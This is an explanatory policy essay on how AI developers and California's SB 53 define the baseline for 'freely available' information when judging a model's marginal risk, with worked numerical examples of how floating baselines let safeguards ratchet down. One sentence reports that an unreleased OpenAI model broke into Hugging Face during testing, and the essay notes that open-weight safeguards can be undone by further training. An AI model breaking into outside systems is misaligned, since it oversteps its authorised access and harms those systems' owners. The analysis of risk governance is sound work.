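# Open-weight models, AI search answers and the baseline for "freely available" information

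## What "freely available" is measured against, and how the comparison can shift

Under the "freely available" standard, an AI model need not withhold information that a person could readily get elsewhere. Large AI companies build versions of this standard into their safety policies. Amazon, for example, considers whether a model gives substantial help beyond public research and existing tools, according to a June 2025 survey of such policies by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

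Applying the rule requires deciding what counts as "elsewhere." A developer judges its model's added help against a baseline, which is the tools and information it assumes people already have. Twenty years ago the baseline would have been books, journals, websites and knowledgeable acquaintances. Today it could also include other companies' AI models, AI search answers and AI-written web pages. Some of these sources have very little protection against misuse. A developer who counts them may end up letting its own model provide whatever the least protected system provides, and the next developer can then point to both. Some people expect this to continue indefinitely as a ratchet, in which each less protected release reduces what the next developer must withhold and the standard never tightens again.

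### Models, safeguards and a question about locks

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can refuse requests, monitor accounts or change the model's behaviour at any time. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download, run and alter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company can release a closed model's weights at any later date, but nobody can withdraw them afterwards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to write, describes a range from models that only the developer uses, through models that outsiders reach over the internet, to models released with weights, training data and code and no restrictions on use. It classes Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as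 open-weight.

Safeguards stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter the text going in and out, and watch accounts for signs of abuse. Users of a hosted model cannot change most of these safeguards. Users of an open-weight model control the whole system and, as Bengio and colleagues explain, can undo the refusal training by training the model further on examples they choose, or delete the code that blocks harmful uses.

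Asking how to pick a pin-tumbler lock, the kind on most front doors, is a harmless request. A row of spring-loaded pins keeps the lock's cylinder from turning until a key lifts each pin to the right height. A picker puts a little turning force on the cylinder and pushes the pins up one at a time until each catches. The model should explain this because it is already widely available in library books, hobby clubs and many videos. A burglar gains almost nothing from also hearing it from a chatbot, while a refusal lets down the locked-out tenant, the hobbyist and the crime novelist.

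If the question instead concerned a flaw in one manufacturer's new lock that no book, club or video had described, the topic would be the same but the argument from availability would no longer apply. If no book described the flaw but one other AI model, with its safeguards removed, did explain it, whether the information was freely available would depend on whether the baseline included that model, which the standard doesn't specify.

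Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the baseline alone. Suppose 5 in 100 beginners can open a practice lock within an hour with no help, 20 can do it with books and videos, and 23 can do it with books, videos and an AI model. The model's uplift over books and videos is 3 in 100. If the comparison group had no help, the uplift would appear to be 18 in 100. Marginal risk is the risk of harm a model adds beyond the baseline. Both uplift and marginal risk shrink when the baseline grows, even if the model doesn't change.

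### The decisions that use a baseline

Developers use a baseline in at least three decisions, and much confusion comes from carrying a verdict from one to another.

One decision is whether to answer a single request, such as the lock question. The test is whether the person asking could readily have found that particular piece of information.

Another question is whether a model crosses a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum calls these "enabling capability thresholds" and cites Meta's example of doctoral-level proficiency in biology, which could matter in a scenario involving biological weapons. This question concerns what a person could do with the whole model over days or weeks, so the public availability of each piece of information does not settle it. A person might ask a model two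 hundred questions whose answers all exist on public pages, so that each request passes the test for single requests. The model may still have picked out the right two hundred pages from millions, corrected the person's mistakes and fitted the instructions to the equipment at hand, which can be a great deal of uplift. Conversely, a model that has crossed a threshold in biology can still provide freely available information on other subjects, such as how locks work.

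Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer must decide how strong its safeguards need to be. The Frontier Model Forum describes separate "acceptable" thresholds for judging whether such a model is safe enough to release with its protections in place. This is the most natural place to consider other companies' products, because a developer can ask whether an extra filter on its own model prevents any harm if people can download an equally able model with no filter. The baseline for this decision need not match the baseline for the capability threshold. At the time of the Forum's 2025 survey, Anthropic assessed its models' raw ability against a fixed 2023 baseline, but its policy also let it reconsider its safeguards in light of what other developers did.

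Including current AI systems in the baseline widens what a model may say in response to a single request. When a developer tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the same baseline makes the model look less dangerous, so stronger safeguards may never be applied. When the developer is choosing safeguards, it is a reason to weaken them. A developer could sensibly include other AI systems in one of these comparisons and exclude them from the others.

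### Where marginal risk came from

Marginal risk became established as an idea in AI policy largely through the debate over open-weight models. By early 2024, the President had ordered the US Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights, and the European Union had just negotiated partial exemptions for such models in its AI Act. Critics of open release warned that the models could be misused for bioweapons, cyberattacks, scams and fake intimate images. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) replied that the useful question was the models' marginal risk, which they defined as the extent to which open models increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technologies such as web search.

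*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out a six-part method for assessing the risk that open models add, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. For spear-phishing, in which a fraudster writes a deceptive email for one particular victim, the analyst first names the threat and the attacker, since a lone fraudster and a state agency work differently. The analyst then describes the existing risk (people already send such emails without open models) and the existing defences, such as spam filters. The last three steps are to look for evidence that open models make things worse, ask how easily the defences could adapt, and write down the assumptions and uncertainties. In the plainest case of no added risk, given in Stanford CRFM's web summary of the paper, an open language model provides biological information that one can find on Wikipedia, which duplicates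 an existing risk. The summary's example of a new risk is fake intimate images of specific people, which users produce by training an open image model further.

The group applied this method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They noted that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong, but does not by itself show that open models had increased the danger. Models were much weaker at the time, and the group expected the answer to change as capabilities and defences developed.

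The 2024 definition allows comparison with closed models or web search, and the two can give opposite results. An open model that explains the unpublished flaw in the lock adds something compared with web search, but little compared with a closed model that already explains it to anyone who asks. Kapoor and colleagues note in the web summary that an analyst may use baselines other than the status quo, including hypothetical ones. Their framework structures the comparison but leaves the analyst to choose the baseline.

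The comparison caught on before people agreed on its reference point. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report*, the first edition of the review that Bengio chairs, recorded a high-level consensus that policymakers should evaluate the openness of AI models by marginal risk. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), published a few months after the Kapoor paper, had already pointed out that for many risks it was unclear whether the baseline was the world with current AI systems or without them, and, if with them, whether it included the company's own earlier models or only those of its competitors. The paper also recommended expressing increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. This distinction matters for the arithmetic below.

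### Baselines before and after AI

Chen and Alaga (2025) state the problem most clearly, in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. (The same paper also circulates as *Marginal Risk Relative to What? Distinguishing Baselines in AI Risk Management*.) A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Chen and Alaga reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently say which baseline they used. They feared a drift toward post-AI baselines, under which each new model may seem to add little risk while the combined risk of all models grows unacceptable. They asked developers to say which baseline they use, to be more open about risk factors, and to prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes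 unacceptably high.

The ratchet depends on whether new AI systems can move the baseline. They cannot move a fixed baseline, because it refers to a past date or only to sources other than AI. A floating baseline includes whatever AI systems are available when the developer makes the judgement. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), describes a 2023 baseline as one in which people have that year's models. A "pre-AI" baseline may therefore include some AI, such as the capable chatbots of 2023, and still be fixed.

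The inconsistency persisted after Chen and Alaga's paper. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. The paper contrasts this with mature safety-critical industries, most of which judge a system against criteria within a stable baseline. Two companies could both report a small marginal risk, but if they used different baselines, nobody could add or compare the results.

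### Matching the least protected system

A made-up scale helps distinguish the ways the baseline can fall. A system's score measures how much dangerous help a determined person can get from it after working around its safeguards, and the worst system available today scores 10. A baseline "falls" when it demands less protection, so on this scale its score rises. The tolerance, *d*, is the amount by which a developer's rule lets a new model exceed the baseline before the developer must add safeguards.

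If *d* is zero and the baseline floats, every developer may match the worst existing system but none may exceed it. Suppose all the careful companies had models at 6 when somebody released one at 10. They may all move to 10, which is a real loss of protection and possibly a sudden one. But it happens only once, because companies that follow the rule cannot release anything above 10, however many of them release models.

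The level gets worse again only if somebody outside the rule releases something worse, say a model at 14. Then everybody may release models at 14, and the level stays there until another outsider releases something worse. An outsider could be a developer with no such policy or someone who steals a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues note that stolen weights of a hosted model would pose risks similar to those of an open release, possibly without any of the mitigations, though as of December 2025 they knew of no confirmed public case. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that irresponsible actors may release risky models and so shift baselines for everyone. This concern is about a few bad releases and depends very little on the number of good ones.

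A rule with zero tolerance has respectable precedents. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The Frontier Model Forum has suggested a similar commitment for AI, to safety standards at least as stringent as the ecosystem's current baseline. Such a rule stops compliant developers from making the worst case worse, provided they measure correctly.

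That proviso matters because errors in estimating the worst existing system push the level up. Suppose the worst system scores 10, and each developer misjudges the current worst by one point, as often too high as too low, and releases at its own estimate. A developer who guesses too low releases a model at 9, which changes nothing because the model at 10 is still available. One who guesses too high releases a model at 11, which becomes the new worst. Since only the high guesses change the level, each release adds half a point on average. After eight releases the level is near 14, even though every developer was trying to follow a rule that allowed no increase.

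Expected releases can shift the baseline just as errors can. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the systems they expect from competitors, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. On the scale, a company would release at 14 today because it expects an outsider to do so next year, even if the outsider never does.

### Accumulation through small tolerances

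Now suppose the baseline floats and each developer may exceed it by a small tolerance, *d* = 1. The worst existing system scores 10, so the first new model may score 11. Once that model is released, the worst existing system scores 11, so the next model may score 12. After *n* releases that each use the full tolerance, the level is 10 + *n* × *d*, which is 18 after eight releases. This happens without any outsider and without any developer breaking its own rule.

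With a fixed baseline and the same tolerance, the first and eighth models may both score 11, because each developer measures from 10. The limit stays at 10 + *d* however many models are released. The table shows the worst system available after each release if every developer goes as far as its rule permits. In the last column, an outsider who ignores the rule makes the fifth release.

| Releases so far | Floating baseline, *d* = 1 | Fixed baseline, *d* = 1 | Floating baseline, *d* = 0, outsider at 14 |
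|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| 4 | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 | 11 | 14 |
| 8 | 18 | 11 | 14 |

The floating rule with a tolerance overtakes the fixed one at the second release. A smaller tolerance only delays this. At *d* = 0.1, the floating rule reaches 11 at the tenth release and passes it at the eleventh. A company's own releases count as much as its rivals', so a single developer can produce the whole increase by comparing each model with its predecessor.

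It also matters whether the tolerance is a fixed amount or a percentage. If each model may be 10% worse than the current worst, eight releases lead to about 21 instead of 18, a small difference. After twenty-four releases, the percentage gives about 98 and the fixed step gives 34. This is why *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* was right to call for increases in absolute terms. It also fits the warning in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to "exponential growth" in risk. The same document grants that comparing a new language model with other language models, instead of with the web, could be valuable for assessing the marginal risk of a release. But it rejects making an open-weight release depend on a comparison with the developer's previous open-weight release, which it calls a slippery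 slope.

Several groups have described how small increases in risk from successive releases can accumulate. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", and Williams and colleagues write of a "boiling frog". The most authoritative account is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where Bengio and colleagues write that these increases can compound into a substantial increase in total risk, even if the marginal risk of each release appears acceptable. They make this point about open-weight models, after describing marginal risk as one approach to evaluating them, and add that estimating how a release will change downstream risk is complex and depends on context.

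Risk can compound under a floating baseline with a tolerance, because the rule doesn't limit the total increase over successive releases. Whether risk has actually climbed this way is uncertain. Developers may stay well inside their tolerance, and releases differ in capability as well as in protection. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as still unclear how much additional risk open-weight models pose compared with closed ones. If that is unclear for the whole class of models, nobody can say with confidence how much any one small step added. This uncertainty is a reason to doubt confident claims that risk has climbed, but it doesn't show that risk hasn't, because a series of steps too small to measure would leave the same uncertainty.

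A fixed baseline restricts only the developers who follow it. If they stop at 11, an outsider can still release a model at 14 or 18, and their stopping does not protect the people exposed to that model. The Frontier Model Forum lists this among the drawbacks of a static standard, which it says could handicap careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

### Relabelling AI output as a public source

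Even if a developer excludes AI systems from the baseline and counts only books, websites and other public sources, the baseline can move, because what AI systems write ends up on websites.

A model at 11 answers a question that no public source had answered. The user pastes the answer into a forum, or a site that publishes machine-written articles prints it, and search engines index the page. A year later, another developer searches the web to see what a person could find without AI and finds the answer. Nothing on the page shows that a model wrote it, so the developer sets the web baseline at 11 and, with *d* = 1, releases a model at 12. Somebody posts that model's answers too. Eight rounds of this lead to 18, as the floating baseline does, but more slowly because each round must wait for the text to spread.

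Relabelling can also let an outsider's release affect the baseline. Under zero tolerance and a baseline of public sources, a reckless release at 14 should change nothing, because the rule does not count AI systems. But the released model's answers do count once they are on ordinary web pages. Relabelling also makes hosted models less reversible than they look. A provider can correct a hosted model within hours of discovering a dangerous answer, but the copies people have posted remain online.

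This differs from the Wikipedia case in the Stanford CRFM summary, where the public page came first and the model that repeated it added little. Here the page exists because of the model. In either case, someone looking today sees the same text on the page and in the model's output, and needs dates or other evidence of origin to tell which came first.

The relabelled page is still available, and a burglar can use it whoever wrote it. For a single request about information that has spread widely, that may be reason enough to answer. But when a developer relies on such pages to judge what a whole model adds or how much protection it needs, the leaks of earlier models are used to justify later ones. A baseline tied to a date avoids this if the assessor can establish what was online on that date, while one tied only to the type of source avoids it only if someone checks who or what wrote the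 pages.

### What the ratchet needs in order to be inevitable

The baseline is bound to keep falling only if several things are all true, including four premises that people tend to leave unstated.

- **AI output counts as available.** The baseline must include other models, or text from them that has passed into ordinary sources.
- **Users switch freely.** Somebody whom one model refuses must be able to go to the least protected one at little cost.
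- **Small increases are acceptable.** Developers must allow themselves a tolerance above zero, or let one in through measurement error.
- **Releases cannot be undone.** Otherwise the worst system could disappear and the baseline could recover.

Whoever writes the standard chooses what counts as freely available and can exclude AI systems, as some developers have done for decisions about capability thresholds. Unprotected systems would still exist, but their existence could not by itself lower the baseline, and relabelling would then be the main problem left to address.

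It is doubtful that people switch freely between models. Williams and colleagues list awareness and ease of switching among the conditions that must hold if weaker safeguards on one model are to leave the total risk of misuse unchanged, and they rate both as questionable. A would-be attacker may not know which system is least protected, or may find it harder to use. Tse and colleagues observe that serving and adapting the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk from altering them comes mainly from well-resourced actors. A beginner may be unable to use such a model even though its weights are public. These are expert judgements more than measurements, and they weaken if cheap services offer the same models ready to use. They suggest that the least protected system available differs from person to person.

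Accumulation depends entirely on the tolerance, which is again a choice. The policies that Williams and colleagues surveyed use words such as "small" and "meaningful" in place of *d*. A developer that wants to keep a floating baseline can set the tolerance to zero, or keep the tolerance and cap the total risk that small steps can add up to. Chen and Alaga's advice to prepare for reducing combined risk is closer to the second option. If the tolerance is zero and the measurements are good, only outsiders can move the baseline, so the claim that it must keep falling becomes a prediction that there will always be another, worse outsider. That prediction may prove correct, but it concerns the behaviour of particular developers and governments and is open to dispute.

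The premise is strongest on irreversibility. Bengio and colleagues say that no one can roll back all copies of a model once its weights are public. They add that when hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub take a model down, this puts a significant barrier in front of many casual malicious users, although motivated ones can still find a copy elsewhere. The provider of a hosted model, by contrast, can withdraw or repair it, and a floating baseline that rested on that model ought to return to its earlier level when that happens. But a developer that had already weakened its safeguards would have to notice the change and act on it.

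The release of open weights cannot be undone, but the danger it poses can still shrink. Kapoor and colleagues account for this in their method by asking how easily society could defend against a new risk. Their examples are better detectors for disinformation and better tools for finding software bugs, both of which open models may help to create. A file that anyone could download in 2026 will still be available in 2030, but what a person can do with it by then will depend partly on what others have done in the meantime.

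## Tying the baseline to a date or to sources other than AI

A fixed baseline can be defined by a date, as in OpenAI's safety policy, or by a type of source, as in a California statute. Both rules exclude an open-weight model released last month, but only the source rule includes a new book written by a person. Each rule depends on its exact wording, which is easy to misremember.

### OpenAI's comparison with 2021

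OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy for deciding when a model needs special protection because it could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has a High capability threshold and a Critical one above it. If a model reaches High in biology, OpenAI will not release it without strong safeguards against misuse.

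A model reaches that threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, relative to "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". "Counterfactual assistance" means uplift. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so the comparison does not start from a complete layperson. Few people in 2021 could read every paywalled journal, so assuming "unlimited access" makes the model's added help look smaller than it would against what a real person could find with a search engine in an evening.

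With a 2021 baseline, the imagined novice has nothing that appeared after 2021, so help that another company's chatbot already gave in 2024 still counts as help from the new model. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the baseline dates from before most people had used a capable chatbot. It still includes whatever AI tools people had in 2021.

OpenAI applies its "net new" test earlier, when it decides which kinds of danger to track. An outcome is net new if people cannot currently bring it about with existing tools "without access to frontier AI". The year 2021 appears only as an example, in brackets after "existing tools and resources", so the test depends mainly on whether the help comes from frontier AI. It is less clear how the test treats weaker AI. An assessor could argue that an open-weight model two generations behind the frontier is an existing tool, and only the bracketed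 date counts against that reading.

The outcome must also be new for a given scale, type of actor and cost. A skilled locksmith with a day and a workshop could always have opened the new lock from the previous section, but it would still be net new for an untrained person to open it in five minutes with a paperclip. OpenAI draws a similar distinction about nuclear weapons, saying that public sources contain basic design information but that building a working weapon takes classified knowledge, expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment.

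Meta also uses the phrase "net new", and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's policy partly informed its own criteria. But according to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta counts other frontier models among the existing tools and resources in its baseline. If a rival has already released a model that makes some outcome possible, a second model with the same ability adds something new under OpenAI's test but not under Meta's.

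Even OpenAI's framework does not use 2021 as its baseline throughout. For AI that speeds up AI research, the company measures against its own researchers in 2024, who already worked with AI tools, so the date is a reference point for speed and does not exclude the effects of earlier AI. The High threshold for cyberattacks has no date. A model crosses it by removing "existing bottlenecks" to cyber operations on a large scale, and somebody could argue that a bottleneck no longer exists if a competitor's model has already removed it.

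The Critical threshold for cyberattacks needs no baseline because it describes an ability outright. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached this threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That finding would stand even if other companies had released equally capable models. It is harder to define a threshold this way for help given to novices, because "help" implies a comparison with what they could do alone.

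OpenAI does consider other companies' current models when it judges safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers the risk those models already pose, and section 4.3 of the framework lets OpenAI reduce its own safeguards, under conditions, after a rival releases a less protected model. The 2021 comparison matters for deciding whether a model is dangerous, but much less for deciding how well OpenAI must protect it.

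### What happened to the dates in 2026

The Frontier Model Forum reported a 2023 baseline for Anthropic. Under it, the imagined novice has two more years of publications than under OpenAI's 2021 baseline, as well as the first popular chatbots. The same model will usually look less dangerous against the 2023 baseline, by an amount that depends on how much those chatbots would help the novice.

The Forum was writing in mid-2025, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in force. Anthropic has since reorganised the policy. Version 3.4 (2026), in effect from 8 July, has chapters on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, with notes on the company's AI Safety Levels, its tiers of protection, in an appendix. The Forum's evidence for the 2023 baseline predates this change, so it can't establish Anthropic's current rule. Anyone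 assessing an Anthropic model now would need to check the comparison stated in the company's risk report.

OpenAI's position is clearer, although the company has announced a rewrite. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the announcement on 18 August. OpenAI had found that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face during testing. The most concrete change was closer monitoring. Automated classifiers sample every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes and aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes. This monitoring uses about 20% more computing.

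OpenAI does not appear to have published its new Preparedness Framework by mid-November 2026. It was still applying the existing one when it classified Astra in September. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", meaning structured safety documentation for training runs. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists an updated Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave, among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, but no new Preparedness Framework. The missing entry is weak evidence, since the company may have published the rewrite elsewhere. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and then to release. The changes OpenAI has described concern the containment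 and monitoring of its own models, and they give no indication either way about the 2021 comparison.

There is better evidence that the 2021 baseline survives. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote separately to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, repeats the comparison with 2021 tools almost word for word in the middle of its three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. California requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish and to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. If OpenAI dropped 2021 from this document, it would probably have to explain why in public. The company chose the year voluntarily, but it now has some legal weight, although the maximum civil penalty is only $1 million.

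OpenAI does not state the 2021 date consistently. It defines the lowest of its three tiers partly as minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", without a year. If search engines now answer questions with AI, a model could offer little advantage over today's search but a large one over search in 2021, and so fit both the lowest tier and the 2021 tier. OpenAI illustrates the 2021 tier with information that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the "open internet", again without a year. An assessor who checked that example against today's internet would be using a baseline that changes over time while believing it was fixed. Repeating "in 2021" in both places would remove the ambiguity.

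### California's clause, phrase by phrase

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Most of those duties concern "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of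 its developer or user.

The legislature then excluded certain risks from the definition. One is the risk from information in a model's answers if that information is also "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model.

The exclusion covers only *information*. When a model carries out a cyberattack itself, the harm comes from what it does, and the exclusion would not obviously apply just because the same attack is described publicly. The exclusion therefore matters mostly for help with weapons. Even there, an expert does more than pass on information, for example by looking at a photograph of a failed attempt and explaining what went wrong. That advice responds to one person's situation, and it is unclear whether a court would treat it as information available elsewhere.

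The phrase *publicly accessible* sets no cutoff date. The clause fixes which kinds of source count but lets their contents change, so a textbook enters the baseline on the day it is published, and a page leaves when it disappears from every public source. The legislature also did not specify how accessible a source must be, so a developer could point to one copy of an obscure manual in a distant university library.

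The phrase "substantially similar form" probably does the most to limit the exclusion. Suppose a patent describes one part of the flaw in the new lock, an engineering paper describes another, and a customer's complaint on a forum describes a third. A model combines them into ten illustrated steps. Each fact is public, but nobody had published anything like the steps. The exclusion doesn't apply on the natural reading, which is sensible because finding and combining scattered facts is a large part of what a capable model adds. But the law does not define "substantially", and the developer makes the first judgement about its own product.

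Finally, the source must be something *other than a foundation model*. The law defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. Unlike the definition of a frontier model, this one has no minimum size. A small open-weight model that runs on a laptop is still a foundation model, so its answers cannot make information publicly accessible under the clause. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins probably falls outside the definition and could count as a source. The clause does not settle whether a web page that a foundation model wrote counts as one.

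SB 53's use of "foundation model" is stricter than the wording of SB 1047, the broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 also excluded harms from publicly accessible information, but only if an ordinary person could reasonably access it, a test of effort that SB 53 lacks. The information also had to come from a source other than a "covered model" or its derivatives, and covered models were those above certain levels of computing power and training cost. An answer from a smaller open-weight model could therefore have counted as publicly accessible, and the baseline would have grown as small models improved. SB 53's wording prevents this. Anyone applying New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 should check whether those texts exclude public information at all, and which AI systems they rule out as sources.

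*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September that year, lists the exclusion among the changes that narrowed the bill in response to opponents, along with the removal of independent audits. The list describes the exclusion as covering information in "substantially the same form as a publicly available source". It omits the condition that the source not be a foundation model, although the full wording appears on the next page. Someone who relied on the list would conclude that another chatbot's answer counts.

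### What the exclusion does for a developer

The clause defines which risks the law covers, and nothing in SB 53 specifies what a chatbot must refuse. The committee describes the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must summarise their assessments when they release a new model. If the exclusion covers a piece of information, the developer need not treat the risk from it as catastrophic in those documents. Otherwise, the developer must describe how it handles the risk, but may still decide what its model will answer. Lock-picking is irrelevant to the law either way, because it is hard to see how it could lead to fifty deaths.

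The definition also affects other duties. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", including harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. After an attack, a developer could argue that it had nothing to report on that ground because the attackers could have found the same instructions in a printed handbook. The law's whistleblower protections also depend partly on the definition. The exclusion may therefore reduce what the public and the state learn about a model, though it does not directly affect the model's answers.

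The definition applies only within that chapter of California law. It doesn't excuse a developer from its obligations under other laws or from its own stricter policy. OpenAI's 2021 comparison is stricter because help that a novice could also get from a 2025 handbook may fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk and still push a model over OpenAI's threshold.

### Three cases under three baselines

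The table shows whether each type of baseline includes three sources. The date-based column uses 2021, and the source-based column uses SB 53's wording. The open-weight model came out after 2021.

| Source of the information | Date-based (2021) | Source-based (SB 53 wording) | Floating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web page from 2015, still online | Included | Included | Included |
| A textbook that a person wrote in 2025 | Excluded | Included | Included |
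| An answer obtainable only from an open-weight model | Excluded | Excluded | Included |

If the owner of the 2015 page deletes it in 2024 and no copies survive, a 2021 baseline still includes it, because people could read it in 2021, but the other two baselines no longer do. A date-based baseline can therefore include too much as well as too little.

The answer for the open-weight model in the date-based column depends on the year. A 2023 baseline may include an open-weight model released early that year, whereas SB 53's wording excludes such a model regardless of its age. Anyone who wants a baseline without any AI should therefore state that directly instead of relying on a year.

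The two fixed baselines give different results when a useful textbook comes out after the baseline date, and the difference can decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Suppose 20 in 100 beginners can open a practice lock with the tools of 2021. Adding a good 2025 textbook raises that to 24, adding an open-weight model raises it to 29, and adding a company's new hosted model raises it to 30. The new model's uplift is 10 in 100 against the 2021 baseline, 6 against all sources other than AI, and 1 against everything else available. If the company requires stronger safeguards at an uplift of 5, both fixed baselines trigger them and the floating one doesn't. At a threshold of 8, only the 2021 baseline does.

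Four of the ten points measured against 2021 come from the textbook, and it seems wrong to count them against the model. This is a good reason to prefer the source-based rule for a single request, where it doesn't matter to the person asking whether the library's textbook came out before or after 2021.

A fixed date has an advantage when a developer is judging whole models against a capability threshold. With 2021 as the baseline, a company can compare its 2025 and 2027 models on one scale and see how much each adds to what people could do before capable chatbots. Under the source-based rule, the baseline shifts as new textbooks come out, so a fall in measured uplift could mean either a weaker model or better human-written sources. A developer that reported both figures could tell how much of the difference came from human publishing, provided it could reconstruct what was available in 2021,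 which is hard.

### Objections to holding the baseline still

Besides warning that a static standard could handicap careful developers, the Frontier Model Forum argues that a company may be unable to sustain one alone and that such a standard ignores changes in the world, including some unrelated to AI.

The handicap comes mostly from the safeguards and much less from the measurement. Suppose a company finds that its model gives novices a lot more help than they could get in 2021. That finding does the company little harm until it responds with filters that refuse legitimate biologists, or with a delayed release, while a competitor does neither. OpenAI's framework already separates measuring the uplift from deciding how to respond. If a company instead measured uplift against its least protected rival, it would have no figure on record to show that it had decided to accept a risk.

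This answer doesn't remove the competitive disadvantage for a company that keeps strong safeguards when its rivals don't. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* summarises a blog post in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI's September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had hurt it competitively. They argued for common standards so that careful developers would not lose out. Their proposal concerns limits on how capable AI systems may become, not baselines for information, but the commercial pressure is the same.

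That pressure makes the complaint about going it alone the strongest of the three. Voluntary commitments change when they become burdensome. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on that version of Anthropic's policy, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) argued that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow in practice. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points apply to baselines. A company that promises strict safeguards against a 2021 standard forever, whatever its competitors do, may well break the promise. A promise to publish its uplift against 2021 is far easier to keep, because a rival's release doesn't make the measurement any harder.

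A law can also spread the burden across developers. SB 53's exclusion applies to every developer the law covers, so none of them gains an advantage under it by counting a competitor's chatbot as a public source. The effect is modest, because the law requires disclosure rather than a particular level of protection and doesn't affect developers outside its reach. OpenAI has also called for international standards, asking for "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards" in a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Those baselines are minimum levels of protection, and companies could agree on them while still disagreeing about whether a 2025 textbook or an open-weight model counts as freely available.

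The objection that the world changes applies much more strongly to a baseline tied to a date than to one tied to a type of source. Laboratory equipment gets cheaper, people write new manuals, and governments improve their defences. A 2021 baseline leaves out these changes, and by 2035 it would describe a world that few assessors remembered well. A baseline tied to non-AI sources includes new manuals automatically. Neither baseline has to include new AI systems to stay realistic about everything else, so the objection is not an argument for a floating baseline.

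### Revising the date on a schedule

A developer could keep its baseline date current by announcing that it will review the baseline year every three years, for example, and publish its reasons for any change. Much of the process for this already exists. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, and OpenAI has committed to assessing its own at least every 12 months and recording material changes in a public changelog. Anthropic adopted a general commitment to re-evaluate its capability thresholds in March 2025, according to its change log. However, these requirements and commitments cover whole frameworks or thresholds, and none sets a timetable for reviewing the baseline year. California's Department of Technology must also recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only for "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier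 developer", not for the exclusion for public information.

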